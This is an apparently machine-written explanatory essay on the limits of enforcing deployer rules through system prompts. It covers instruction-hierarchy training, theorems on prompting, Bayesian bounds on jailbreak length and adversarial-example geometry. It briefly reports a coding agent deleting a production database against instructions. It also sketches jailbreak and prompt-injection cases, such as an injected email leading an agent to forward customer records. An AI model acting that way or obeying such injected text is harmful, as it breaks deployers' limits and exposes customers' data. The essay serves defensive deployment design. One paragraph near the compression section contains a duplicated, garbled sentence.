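# What impossibility results for prompt-based rule enforcement imply for deployment design

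## What is a prompt-level rule, and what would it take to enforce one?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Organisations use such models to build chatbots, writing aids and agents. An agent is a model that can act through connected tools, such as email or a database. Deployers usually have rules for what their model may do, and they commonly write them in ordinary language in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and is meant to take priority over whatever follows. These are prompt-level rules. A prompt-level rule is part of the model's input, and it takes effect only if the model then produces output that complies.

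Theorems and experiments suggest limits on how reliable prompt-level rules can become, for several reasons. A prompt can change the behavior of a model with fixed parameters only to a limited extent. Attackers can search for inputs that defeat a rule. Some rules are impossible for any program to check exactly, and others depend on facts that never appear in the conversation. Whether a deployer should do something else, and what, depends on which of these problems affects each rule.

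Take a retailer whose customer-service agent can issue refunds, send email and look up customer records. Its system prompt contains four rules:

- (a) Issue no refund above $500 without a manager's approval.
- (b) Send no customer record outside the company.
- (c) Give no advice that could injure someone.
- (d) Do not flatter the customer.

Writing those four lines takes a few minutes, and changing one takes less. No programmer has to touch the refund system. In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research says that a deployer can attempt any policy just by writing a prompt. Baracaldo attributes the method's popularity to that ease and nicknames it "Pretty Please" enforcement. For a rule like (d), there was no earlier method, because conventional software cannot recognise flattery. Real system prompts contain several rules at once. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025)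 found an average of 5.1 checkable rules per prompt in those they collected from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, two public collections of custom chatbots.

According to Baracaldo, it is fine to tell a model what to do, but a mistake to assume that describing the desired behaviour enforces it. For example, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

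### How the rules reach the model

Programmers handle a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant, tool) and some content, but the model receives a single string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source library, gives an example in which a system message tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat. The library joins the two messages, with a short marker before each to indicate whose turn begins, and the model continues the resulting string.

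The markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Hugging Face compares two chat models that use different markers, though both were built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

For the retailer's agent, the sequence starts with the system prompt and its four rules, followed by the customer's first message. When the agent needs a record, it writes the name of a tool and its arguments. The application runs the tool and appends the result as a new message, and the model continues from the longer sequence. Help-centre articles and incoming emails enter the sequence the same way. By the time the agent decides on a refund, rule (a) may be thousands of tokens back, in the same sequence as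 text that strangers wrote.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, makes clear that the application sets the role labels, so a customer cannot relabel a complaint as a system message. But any influence a label has on the output comes from training.

### A ranking that training teaches

This training goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024). They attributed several kinds of attack to the fact that models often gave text from users and third parties the same priority as the deployer's instructions. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results, and using examples to teach models this ranking.

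They made two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranking text. This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model became somewhat more likely to ignore or refuse harmless requests.

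OpenAI has since refined both the ranking and the training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses four ranks: system, developer, user, tool. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages, so a deployer's system prompt is a developer message.) The paper defines the intended behaviour with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let C₁ be the responses that the highest-ranking instructions allow. Then B₁ is the overlap of B₀ and C₁. The next rank allows a set C₂, and B₂ is the overlap of B₁ and C₂. If that overlap is empty, B₂ is B₁ and the lower-ranking instruction drops out. The same step repeats down the ranks. If a customer asks the retailer's agent to answer in Spanish, some responses satisfy both the customer and the four rules, so both apply. If the customer demands $900 immediately and no manager has approved it, no response satisfies both, and the demand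 should have no effect.

No component of a deployed system computes these overlaps. They determine what earns a reward in training, and the trained model approximates the result. Guo and colleagues had a second model write conflicting messages and used small programs to grade the responses. Their version of GPT-5-Mini followed the ranking in 94.1% of cases on average over 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which is a large improvement but still leaves failures in more than one case in ten.

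Mu and colleagues write that precedence, unlike in ordinary computer security, is "not directly programmed but learned", which exposes it to accidental errors as well as manipulation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can never cover every possible behaviour, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly elsewhere. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide evidence about what models learn instead of the ranking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they examined models' internal activity and found that it tracked who a text sounds like more closely than how the text is labelled.

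Databases solve the corresponding problem completely with parameterised queries. The application sends a command with a blank in it, such as an instruction to find the customer with a given name. The database determines the operation from the command alone and treats whatever fills the blank only as a value. If someone types a destructive command into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

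Language models have no equivalent step, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may do so, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

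Wallace and colleagues had used the same comparison with databases and operating systems, but more hopefully, to argue that models also needed privileges and that training could supply them. David C regards such training as an overlay on a technology that makes no such distinction. The results of Guo and colleagues fit the second view better, because their training raised a percentage without guaranteeing the separation, whereas a parameterised query always keeps data separate from commands.

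### Three ways a rule fails

In a jailbreak, users themselves get the model to break its rules. A customer of the retailer might get $900 from the agent by setting up an elaborate role-play in which it is a generous shop owner.

Prompt injection involves a third party. Suppose the agent opens an email from a supplier, and the email contains a line telling it to forward the customer's file to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it breaks rule (b), although neither the customer nor the retailer wanted that. Tools make injection more dangerous. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports security researcher Ariel Fogel's observation that an injection once produced a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions.

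Papers define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Wallace and colleagues call a prompt injection "direct" when the text comes from the user, and keep "jailbreak" for attempts to escape the safety behaviour a model learns in training. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by source, as above, with a user's instruction overriding the system's in a jailbreak and a tool result overriding the user's in prompt injection.

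Rules also fail with no attacker present. A customer honestly asks for a $640 refund on a broken fridge, and the agent pays without checking for an approval. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies a similar case, a simulated airline agent. A written policy told the model which bookings it could cancel, but the cancellation tool checked only that the booking existed. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. That figure includes wrong states that no broken rule caused, so it is better evidence of how often failures go unreported than of how often agents break rules. Still, the newer GPT-5.2 also attempted changes that the policy forbade.

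Sometimes the rule itself goes missing. Agents that run for a long time often replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and *Ghost in the Context* (2026) warns that *Ghost in the Context* (2026)

Long-running agents often replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and *Ghost in the Context* warns that a summary can weaken a policy while still appearing to state it. For example, "No refund above $500 without a manager's approval" might become "be careful with large refunds".

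The three failures call for different remedies. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent would prevent the forwarded-file failure but not the fridge failure. A deployer can estimate the rate of ordinary lapses from normal traffic, while the success of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience.

### What would count as enforcement

Enforcing a rule requires a check that works even when the model does not follow the rule. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines three standards for a program that reads each output and either blocks or passes it. The program is sound if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce on any prompt, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both.

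It is trivial to make a check either sound or permissive. A check that blocks all refunds is sound for rule (a) but useless to a shop, while one that allows every refund is permissive. Achieving both at once is harder, and how hard depends on the rule. Baracaldo distinguishes strict rules from fuzzy ones, and hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model's judgement. Rule (a) is strict because it depends on an amount and an approval. Rule (d) is fuzzy, and Baracaldo sees only soft ways to enforce it.

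Soundness is a worst-case standard, so a single forbidden output that gets through refutes it. Most published measurements are averages over a set of test cases, and a system can score well on them without being sound. Suppose rule (b) fails in one conversation in a thousand, independently each time. The chance of at least one leak in n conversations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% after a thousand. A retailer might accept one failure in a thousand for overpaid refunds but not for customer files. Attackers raise the failure rate because they look for conversations that fail and reuse them.

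Amer and colleagues stress that their theorems put no lower bound on the average error, so a check that can never be exact may still work well in ordinary use. They recommend that a rule defined by meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use the rate applies to, and the adversary the rule assumes. For rule (b), that could mean at most one leak per 100,000 conversations on last year's traffic, plus a separate limit for an attacker who knows the defence and has a thousand attempts.

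"Impossibility" in this field therefore means only that no method in a defined class meets a defined standard under stated assumptions. For Amer and colleagues, the class is programs that judge outputs, the standard is exactness, and the assumption is that the model can produce any finite string. For some policies, no such program is exact. A deployer can still accept a lower standard or use a method outside the class. For example, a program placed between the agent and the refund tool can compare the amount with 500 and check for the manager's approval without interpreting the conversation.

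## How far can a prompt change what a fixed model does?

A system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, the numbers set in training, whereas fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) does. Theoretical results on which behaviours a deployer can produce through the prompt alone seem to conflict. Some theorists have proved that a prompt can make a model compute anything a computer can. Others have proved that no prompt, however long, can make certain models handle a task with only two examples.

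### What a prefix does to one attention layer

Today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer updates one vector (a list of numbers) per token in two steps. An attention step gathers information from the tokens so far, and then a small network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately.

To update a token, attention gives each token up to that point a positive weight, which depends on how well the two match, and a value, which is the information passed on. The result is the weighted average of the values. Let C be the total weight of the content (here, the conversation) and o the average it produces alone. Now place a prefix, such as a system prompt, in front. Let P be the total weight of the prefix tokens and p the weighted average of their values. The new output is

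o′ = (C·o + P·p) / (C + P) = (1 − α)·o + α·p, where α = P / (C + P).

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that adding a prefix makes an attention layer's output a mix of its old output and a term from the prefix. The prefix cannot change the relative attention over the content that follows. If one word of a customer's message drew three times as much attention as another, it still does. The paper concludes that prompting can only bias the layer's output. This applies to ordinary text prompts and to soft prompts, which consist of trained vectors that need not match any real token.

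For example, suppose two content tokens have weights 3 and 1 and values 10 and 2, so the output is (3·10 + 1·2)/4 = 8. Adding a prefix token with weight 4 and value 0 makes α one half, and the output falls to 4.

A second input has the same final token and the same weights, but its values are 2 and 10. Without a prefix, its output is 4. Suppose the deployer wants the first input to give 4 and the second to give 8. Fine-tuning could do this by exchanging the weights 3 and 1. The prefix above gives 4 and 2, and no other prefix works either. Since α and p are the same for both inputs, the first output always exceeds the second by 4(1 − α), which is positive, while the deployer needs a difference of −4.

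### The dispute over deep models

Real models have many layers. After the first, the content's vectors carry information from the prefix, so the proportions among their attention weights can change. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in large models using prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input at each attention layer. The prefixes changed the attention patterns considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. Yet prefix-tuning performed badly, which suggests that Petrov and colleagues' limit does not explain its failures in deep models.

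The *PrefixMemory-Tuning* paper attributes prefix-tuning's weak results to α, the weight on the prefix, instead. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes most of the weight, leaving the particular input with too little influence. When the input is much longer, the prefix has little effect. With Llama 2 7B and one training example per category, prefix-tuning scored 21.3% on a set of BigBench tasks, against 67.4% for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. A new method that moved the prefix out of the weighted average scored 71.2%. This result supports the explanation, but the new method also replaced the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix, which could account for some of the gain.

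Rules in a system prompt compete for the model's attention with everything that enters the context later, including text an attacker adds. If the model spread its attention evenly across tokens, a 500-token system prompt would get half of it alongside a 500-token conversation and about 1% alongside a 50,000-token one. Trained models do not spread attention evenly and can give a relevant rule far more than its share, so the competition matters more to deployers than these exact proportions.

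### Tasks that no prompt can solve

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that no prompt, however long, can make a one-layer transformer produce the required outputs for both of two specially constructed inputs. The inputs end in the same token. When the layer updates that token, any prompt shifts both results in the same direction, although by different amounts. The proof uses inputs and outputs for which no single direction would move both results to their required outputs.

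Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also tested the construction on small networks with ten numbers per token. Beyond a certain length, extra soft-prompt tokens stopped reducing the error, while fine-tuning the MLP brought it almost to zero. The proof requires some technical conditions on the network's weights, and they list the extension to several layers as open work. The limits they proved also hold for text prompts, because a soft prompt can reproduce any text prompt.

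Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, removed most of those conditions for one layer. For transformers of any depth, they showed that the number of arbitrarily chosen answers a prompt can make a model give, each to a different question, grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Small changes to a prompt produce only limited changes in the output, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable results. As the number of questions rises, the possible lists of answers soon outnumber those results.

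Meyer and colleagues also prove a cap that holds for prompts of any length. Because attention takes averages, a very long prompt affects the output mainly through its mix of tokens, and only finitely many mixes are distinguishable. Ignoring smaller terms, the proven cap is about (2Lr)^d, where d is the number of entries in each token's vector, r bounds the vectors' size and L measures how sharply the output responds to the input. With d = 768, as in the older model BERT, and Lr as low as 1, the cap exceeds 10²³⁰ pairs. No deployer will reach that, though the true limit could be much lower.

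A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ text prompts of length n, so these prompts can produce at most Vⁿ different behaviours in a fixed model. For V = 100,000 and n = 500, that limit is 10²⁵⁰⁰. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign "allow" or "refuse" to each of N requests, which exceeds the limit once N reaches 8,305. For some assignments of that size, therefore, no 500-token prompt can make the model follow them.

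But most of the decision tables that no prompt can produce are lists with no pattern. A rule like "Refuse every refund above $500 without approval" covers an unlimited number of requests in a few words, because the decisions follow a pattern and the model already has the concepts needed to apply it.

### Limits specific to text prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results on ordinary text. Hard prompts are prompts made of real tokens. The paper defines a task as a finite set of queries, each with an exact answer text, and uses one prompt for all of them. A prompt succeeds if the model then assigns the right answers high enough probability on average. Its length must be polynomial, meaning at most a constant times a fixed power of the length of the longest answer.

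The first limit is that such prompts cannot produce every set of answers. The proof takes two queries of equal length whose answers share a long opening and differ only in the last token. There are finitely many short prompts, so the opening can be chosen so that none of them makes the model produce it, and any prompt that works must be long. By the last token, attention is averaging over the long prompt and opening, so the difference between the queries has almost no influence. The model's predictions for that token are then nearly the same for both queries, and it cannot give the correct token more than 55% probability in both cases. The task used in this proof is unlike any rule a retailer would write.

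Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard by converting a logic puzzle into a transformer. Each variable in the puzzle gets a token, and the token's share of the prompt encodes whether the variable is true. The transformer produces the required answer only if the prompt encodes a solution, so a general method for finding prompts would also solve the puzzles. The problem is NP-hard even for a task with a single query.

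The result concerns the best possible prompt for the hardest cases, including specially built models. Yu and colleagues note that it does not extend to the locally optimal prompts that practical search methods usually find. A deployer who needs adequate wording for rule (a) may find it on the first try.

Prompt length relative to answer length creates two further problems. If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its average effect per token shrinks towards zero, though it may still shape the opening. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all queries of the same length that end in the same token. When N such queries have different correct answers, the model does about as well as guessing among the N. Keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's avoids both problems, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for some transformers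 and tasks.

They illustrated these effects with 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was an instruction to write a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was a hint giving the key idea of the problem's solution, at about a tenth of the solution's length. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems were solved on the first attempt.

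| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short request | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short request did not improve performance, although it tended to delay the first mistake. With all 90 hints, the models sometimes applied an idea from the wrong problem, but they did much better than with no prompt, so the hints had not drowned out the query in the way the theorem describes. The experiment is weak evidence about length alone, because the hints also added information from the solutions, which the short request did not contain.

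A prompt's score on sample cases reliably predicts its score on new ones, for every model and every pattern of use, only if the number of cases is large relative to the prompt's length. The reason is again the number of possible prompts. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until it passes 50 test conversations may have found wording that suits only those 50. For prompts of up to 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the worst-case formula requires about 19 million cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the two scores differ by at most five percentage points. If the deployer settles the wording first and then tests it on fresh cases, standard statistics give the same assurance with fewer than a thousand.

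### Why other theorems prove the opposite

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing complete. There is a single transformer of finite size that can calculate any function a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a very simple language, with instructions to move along a tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction or halt. The transformer executes the program by writing out each step as text, and a separate procedure then reads the answer from that text.

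Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove a positive theorem. For any chosen error and any limit on how sharply a function may vary, they construct a single transformer that can approximate every function within that limit to within that error, given the right soft prompt for each function. In effect, the transformer contains a finite catalogue of functions, and the prompt selects one.

Both positive theorems use a transformer designed so that, for every function, some prompt makes it compute that function. In the one-layer theorem, the model is given first, and the task is then chosen so that no prompt can make the model perform it. These results are compatible because prompts can change some models more than others. Meyer and colleagues object that we can learn little about pretrained transformers from the designed ones. They calculate that one published construction would need a prompt with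 more than 10^(10⁶⁴⁰) numbers to memorise two short question-and-answer pairs.

The incompleteness theorem of Yu and colleagues applies to every transformer of the type they define, including any designed for the purpose, so the special construction they point to in Qiu and colleagues' work does not fully explain why the results differ. The proofs also differ in two more specific ways. First, Qiu and colleagues' transformer has exact arithmetic and an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best match, so it can retrieve one token from a text of any length. In Yu and colleagues' proof, attention spreads its weight, and the influence of any single token fades as the text grows. Second, Qiu and colleagues let the model write out its working, whereas Yu and colleagues require the exact answer text.

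Deployed models generally spread their attention, as the negative theorem assumes, but many also write out their working, as the positive theorem assumes. Neither theorem establishes what a particular commercial model can do.

### What follows for the retailer's rules

The negative theorems prove that a prompt cannot produce some behaviours, but their examples are arbitrary tables or artificial pairs of answers. None of the theorems shows that a prompt cannot convey a rule as simple as (a), the refund limit. If an agent obeys rule (a) in most conversations, the prompt has evidently conveyed it. The remaining lapses are failures of reliability. Tests of how many instructions a model can follow at once measure these failures more directly.

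The count starts to matter when a rule has many exceptions. Suppose the retailer has negotiated individual refund limits with 20,000 business customers, each at one of 16 levels. At 4 bits each, the limits take 80,000 bits to specify. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so the prompt would need more than 4,800 tokens even in a perfect code, and many more in readable text. A database can store the limits and supply the one that applies. The same applies to rule (b) if "outside the company" depends on a long list of approved partners.

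Rules (c) and (d), on dangerous advice and flattery, are short, but they rely on concepts the model must already have. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that starts from the range of tasks in its training and treats the prompt as evidence about which task it now faces. On this view, a prompt works well when it points to something the model has learned. Some target tasks cannot be achieved through prompting and can only be achieved by changing the model's parameters.

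A retailer may consider some replies flattery that its model has learned to treat as ordinary politeness. Examples in the prompt might correct this, or the model might be unable to make the distinction without fine-tuning. The retailer cannot tell which from the theorems and would have to test it.

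## Can an adversary always find an input that overrides a rule?

Even a rule that the prompt conveys well may fail when someone writes text to defeat it. Two bodies of theory suggest that such text often exists. One treats a language model as a blend of good and bad behaviour and calculates how much text it takes to shift the balance toward the bad. The other comes from research on image classifiers and relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

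### A model as a mixture of two behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduced a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might produce next. The framework writes the model's probability for any text s as

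P(s) = α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s).

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives any input. For the retailer's agent, P₋ might resemble the writing of a shop assistant who ignores company policy.

By Bayes' rule, once the model has read s, the weight of P₋ becomes

α·P₋(s) / (α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s)).

Text that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore raises the weight of P₋. The logarithm of the odds makes the calculation easier:

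ln(new odds of P₋) = ln(α / (1 − α)) + ln(P₋(s) / P₊(s)).

The last term measures the evidence in the text. If each sentence adds β on average, n sentences add nβ. The two components have equal weight when nβ = ln((1 − α)/α), or n ≈ ln(1/α)/β for small α.

If α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.5, P₋ has more than half the weight after 28 sentences, because ln(10⁶) is about 13.8 and 13.8 / 0.5 is about 27.6. Its weight is about 2% after 20 sentences, 55% after 28 and 98% after 35. If training made the bad component a million times rarer, with α = 10⁻¹², it would take 56 sentences to pass half. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making a model misbehave far less often unprompted only modestly increases the amount of text needed to make it misbehave.

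The theorem itself has two main conditions. The average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Text typical of P₋ must also keep supplying more than β of evidence per sentence on average, however long it already is. Then, for any ε above zero, some prompt of

(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the whole model's score below γ + ε. With ε = 0.1, the example needs about 35 sentences. The proof is short. The average evidence in n sentences typical of P₋ exceeds nβ, so at least one such text must contain that much.

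Generating N answers and keeping the best adds ln(N)/β to the length in the theorem, or about nine sentences for 100 answers in the example, but it does not remove the problem.

### What a system prompt adds

Wolf and colleagues also proved a theorem about what they call preset aligning prompts, fixed texts placed before the conversation to improve behaviour. In the mixture model, such a text supplies evidence for P₊, which later text has to outweigh. For an aligning prompt of |s₀| sentences, the sufficient length becomes

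(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) + (β′/β)·|s₀| + (σ/β)·√(|s₀|/δ) + 1.

The new quantity β′ caps the average evidence per sentence that well-behaved text supplies for P₊, and σ limits how much the evidence varies. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. (The published statement has δ in place of ε in the first bracket, but the proof gives ε.)

Wolf and colleagues estimated β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35 from measurements on Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. With those ratios and δ = 0.1, a system prompt containing the retailer's four rules adds about nine sentences to the sufficient length, and a 40-sentence prompt adds about 68.

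The theorem's formula gives a length of text that is enough for an attacker, but the paper notes that shorter texts may also work. The theorem therefore does not prove that longer system prompts protect better, although the paper describes the attacker's text as having to grow in proportion to the aligning prompt. The theorem also assumes that the aligning prompt is a sample of what P₊ would write. A list of rules is a different kind of text, and may supply more or less evidence than the formula allows for. In the paper's experiment with Llama 2, a default aligning prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

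In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. A refusal is typical of P₊, so it makes further refusals more likely. The theorem for conversations therefore requires more total text from the attacker than the theorem for a single message. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies the same kind of Bayesian updating to defences written into prompts, but with a range of latent concepts instead of two components. Its derivation assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent once the concept is fixed, which is rarely true of sentences in a conversation.

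### How well the mixture describes real models

No one knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated P₋ with a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20, which is 40 times the value in the example above. The estimated ratio ln(1/α)/β was three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour changed. This agreement supports the mechanism, but only for one small, old model and a few personality traits and opinions.

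They also found that β was about five times smaller in the model before it was trained on human preferences. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so that less text is needed to bring it out.

β may not be constant. A later paper, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), models how a language model's odds between two personas change as it reads more examples. In that model, the evidence follows a power law and grows more slowly than the number of examples. If n sentences supplied 0.5·√n of evidence in total, instead of 0.5·n, the example with α = 10⁻⁶ would need about 764 sentences instead of 28.

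*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses a similar sum for models that take images as well as text. Safety training sets the starting odds, harmful examples add evidence, benign examples subtract it, and redundant examples count for less. If the total evidence grows without limit, an attack with enough text will succeed, although the text may exceed what the model can read at once. If the total levels off below ln(1/α), the attack fails at any length.

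The most demanding assumption is that P₋ stays bad after every prompt. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but neither part has to keep misbehaving whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues point to signs that models represent good and bad text in separate clusters, which makes the assumption plausible for broad traits such as rudeness. It is less obvious that a model contains a component that overpays refunds whatever the prompt, and the theorem provides no way to check whether it does.

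The theorem also does not apply when α is zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that common training methods cannot reduce α to zero, because they make some outputs less likely without making any impossible. In their tests, adding more filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model. Because they identified harm by keywords, some of the remaining outputs may be harmless text that contained those keywords.

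Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires more than a positive probability. A deployer can ignore an output with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ if no prompt can raise it. The theorem concerns behaviour that a prompt can make almost certain. Even then, a deployer can make an action impossible without changing the model. If the retailer's agent has no tool for sending email, it might write that it has sent a customer's file, but it will not have sent it.

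### Why errors lie nearby in high dimensions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers first studied them in images. An agent that decides whether to allow a refund also classifies inputs, so the same theory might apply to its rules.

A picture described by n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional space, and such spaces have a property called concentration of measure. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, about 10% of the surface lies within a distance of 0.1 from the equator. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,001 dimensions, over 99% does. More generally, if a region of any shape covers half of such a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere is in it or close to it.

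Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose the data lie on a sphere in n dimensions, and the classifier assigns some class to at most half of the sphere. Draw a random point from that class. With probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels the point or gives a different label to some point within distance ε. V is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the sphere. For a class spread evenly over half the sphere, V is 2. With ε = 0.1 and n = 101, the guarantee covers at least 24% of points. With n = 1,001, it covers at least 99.2%, even though opposite points on the sphere are about 3.14 apart. The result holds for every classifier, however it was trained.

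The theorem counts any change of label, including a correct one. A refund request for $499 and one for $501 are close together and should get different answers under rule (a). Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, instead measured the distance to inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, they proved that a classifier with accuracy p has an error within an average distance of roughly

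Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million.

A network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, made no errors on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found errors, on average 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A retailer's tests on sample conversations could miss errors in the same way.

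*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved comparable limits for data from a smooth generative model, meaning one that turns random numbers into realistic data so that small changes in the numbers make only small changes in the data.

### Whether real data fit the theorems

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how vulnerable a classifier must be given the geometry of real image datasets. They searched for a set of misclassified images that would grow as little as possible when expanded to include every image an attacker could move into it by slightly changing each pixel.

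On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a leading robust classifier mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered images and 53.0% of attacked ones. The search found an error set of similar size, about 14%, that grew to only 29.2% under attack. Concentration therefore explains an error rate of at most about 29% under attack, and something else must explain the remaining 24 percentage points. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, where the error set grew to 8.3% and the classifier's observed error rate under attack was 10.7%.

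Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST with another measure. They constructed a set containing 1% of the images that was on average 6.59 away from the rest. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away, so the geometry allowed a much more robust classifier than the one they had trained.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier generally requires most of the data in at least one class to lie within a very small part of the input space. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes might occupy the same small region. But if each class occupies its own small region, and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. It can assign each region and its surroundings to the class found there.

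The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for such data because V is too large. In the example with 1,001 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the guarantee disappears once V exceeds about 237. Pal and colleagues construct a class whose density has no upper limit, so the formula guarantees nothing about it. They show that a flat boundary classifies this class robustly.

Meaningful text also makes up a tiny fraction of all possible token sequences, so the geometric theorems may not apply to it either. For many rules, though, the forbidden cases are close to the permitted ones. The $499 and $501 requests differ by a few characters, and a manager's real approval may look exactly like a forged one.

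The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result for spheres "a warning about geometry" and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Shafahi and colleagues say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change to the input.

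### What counts as a small change to a text

Measuring the size of a change is harder for text than for images. A pixel can become imperceptibly brighter, but the smallest edit to a text changes a whole token. The number of words changed also doesn't reliably show how much the meaning changed, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

Researchers use several substitutes. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) applies edit distance to different ways of dividing the same text into tokens. The meaning is guaranteed to stay the same because the text does not change, but this covers only a narrow kind of change to the input.

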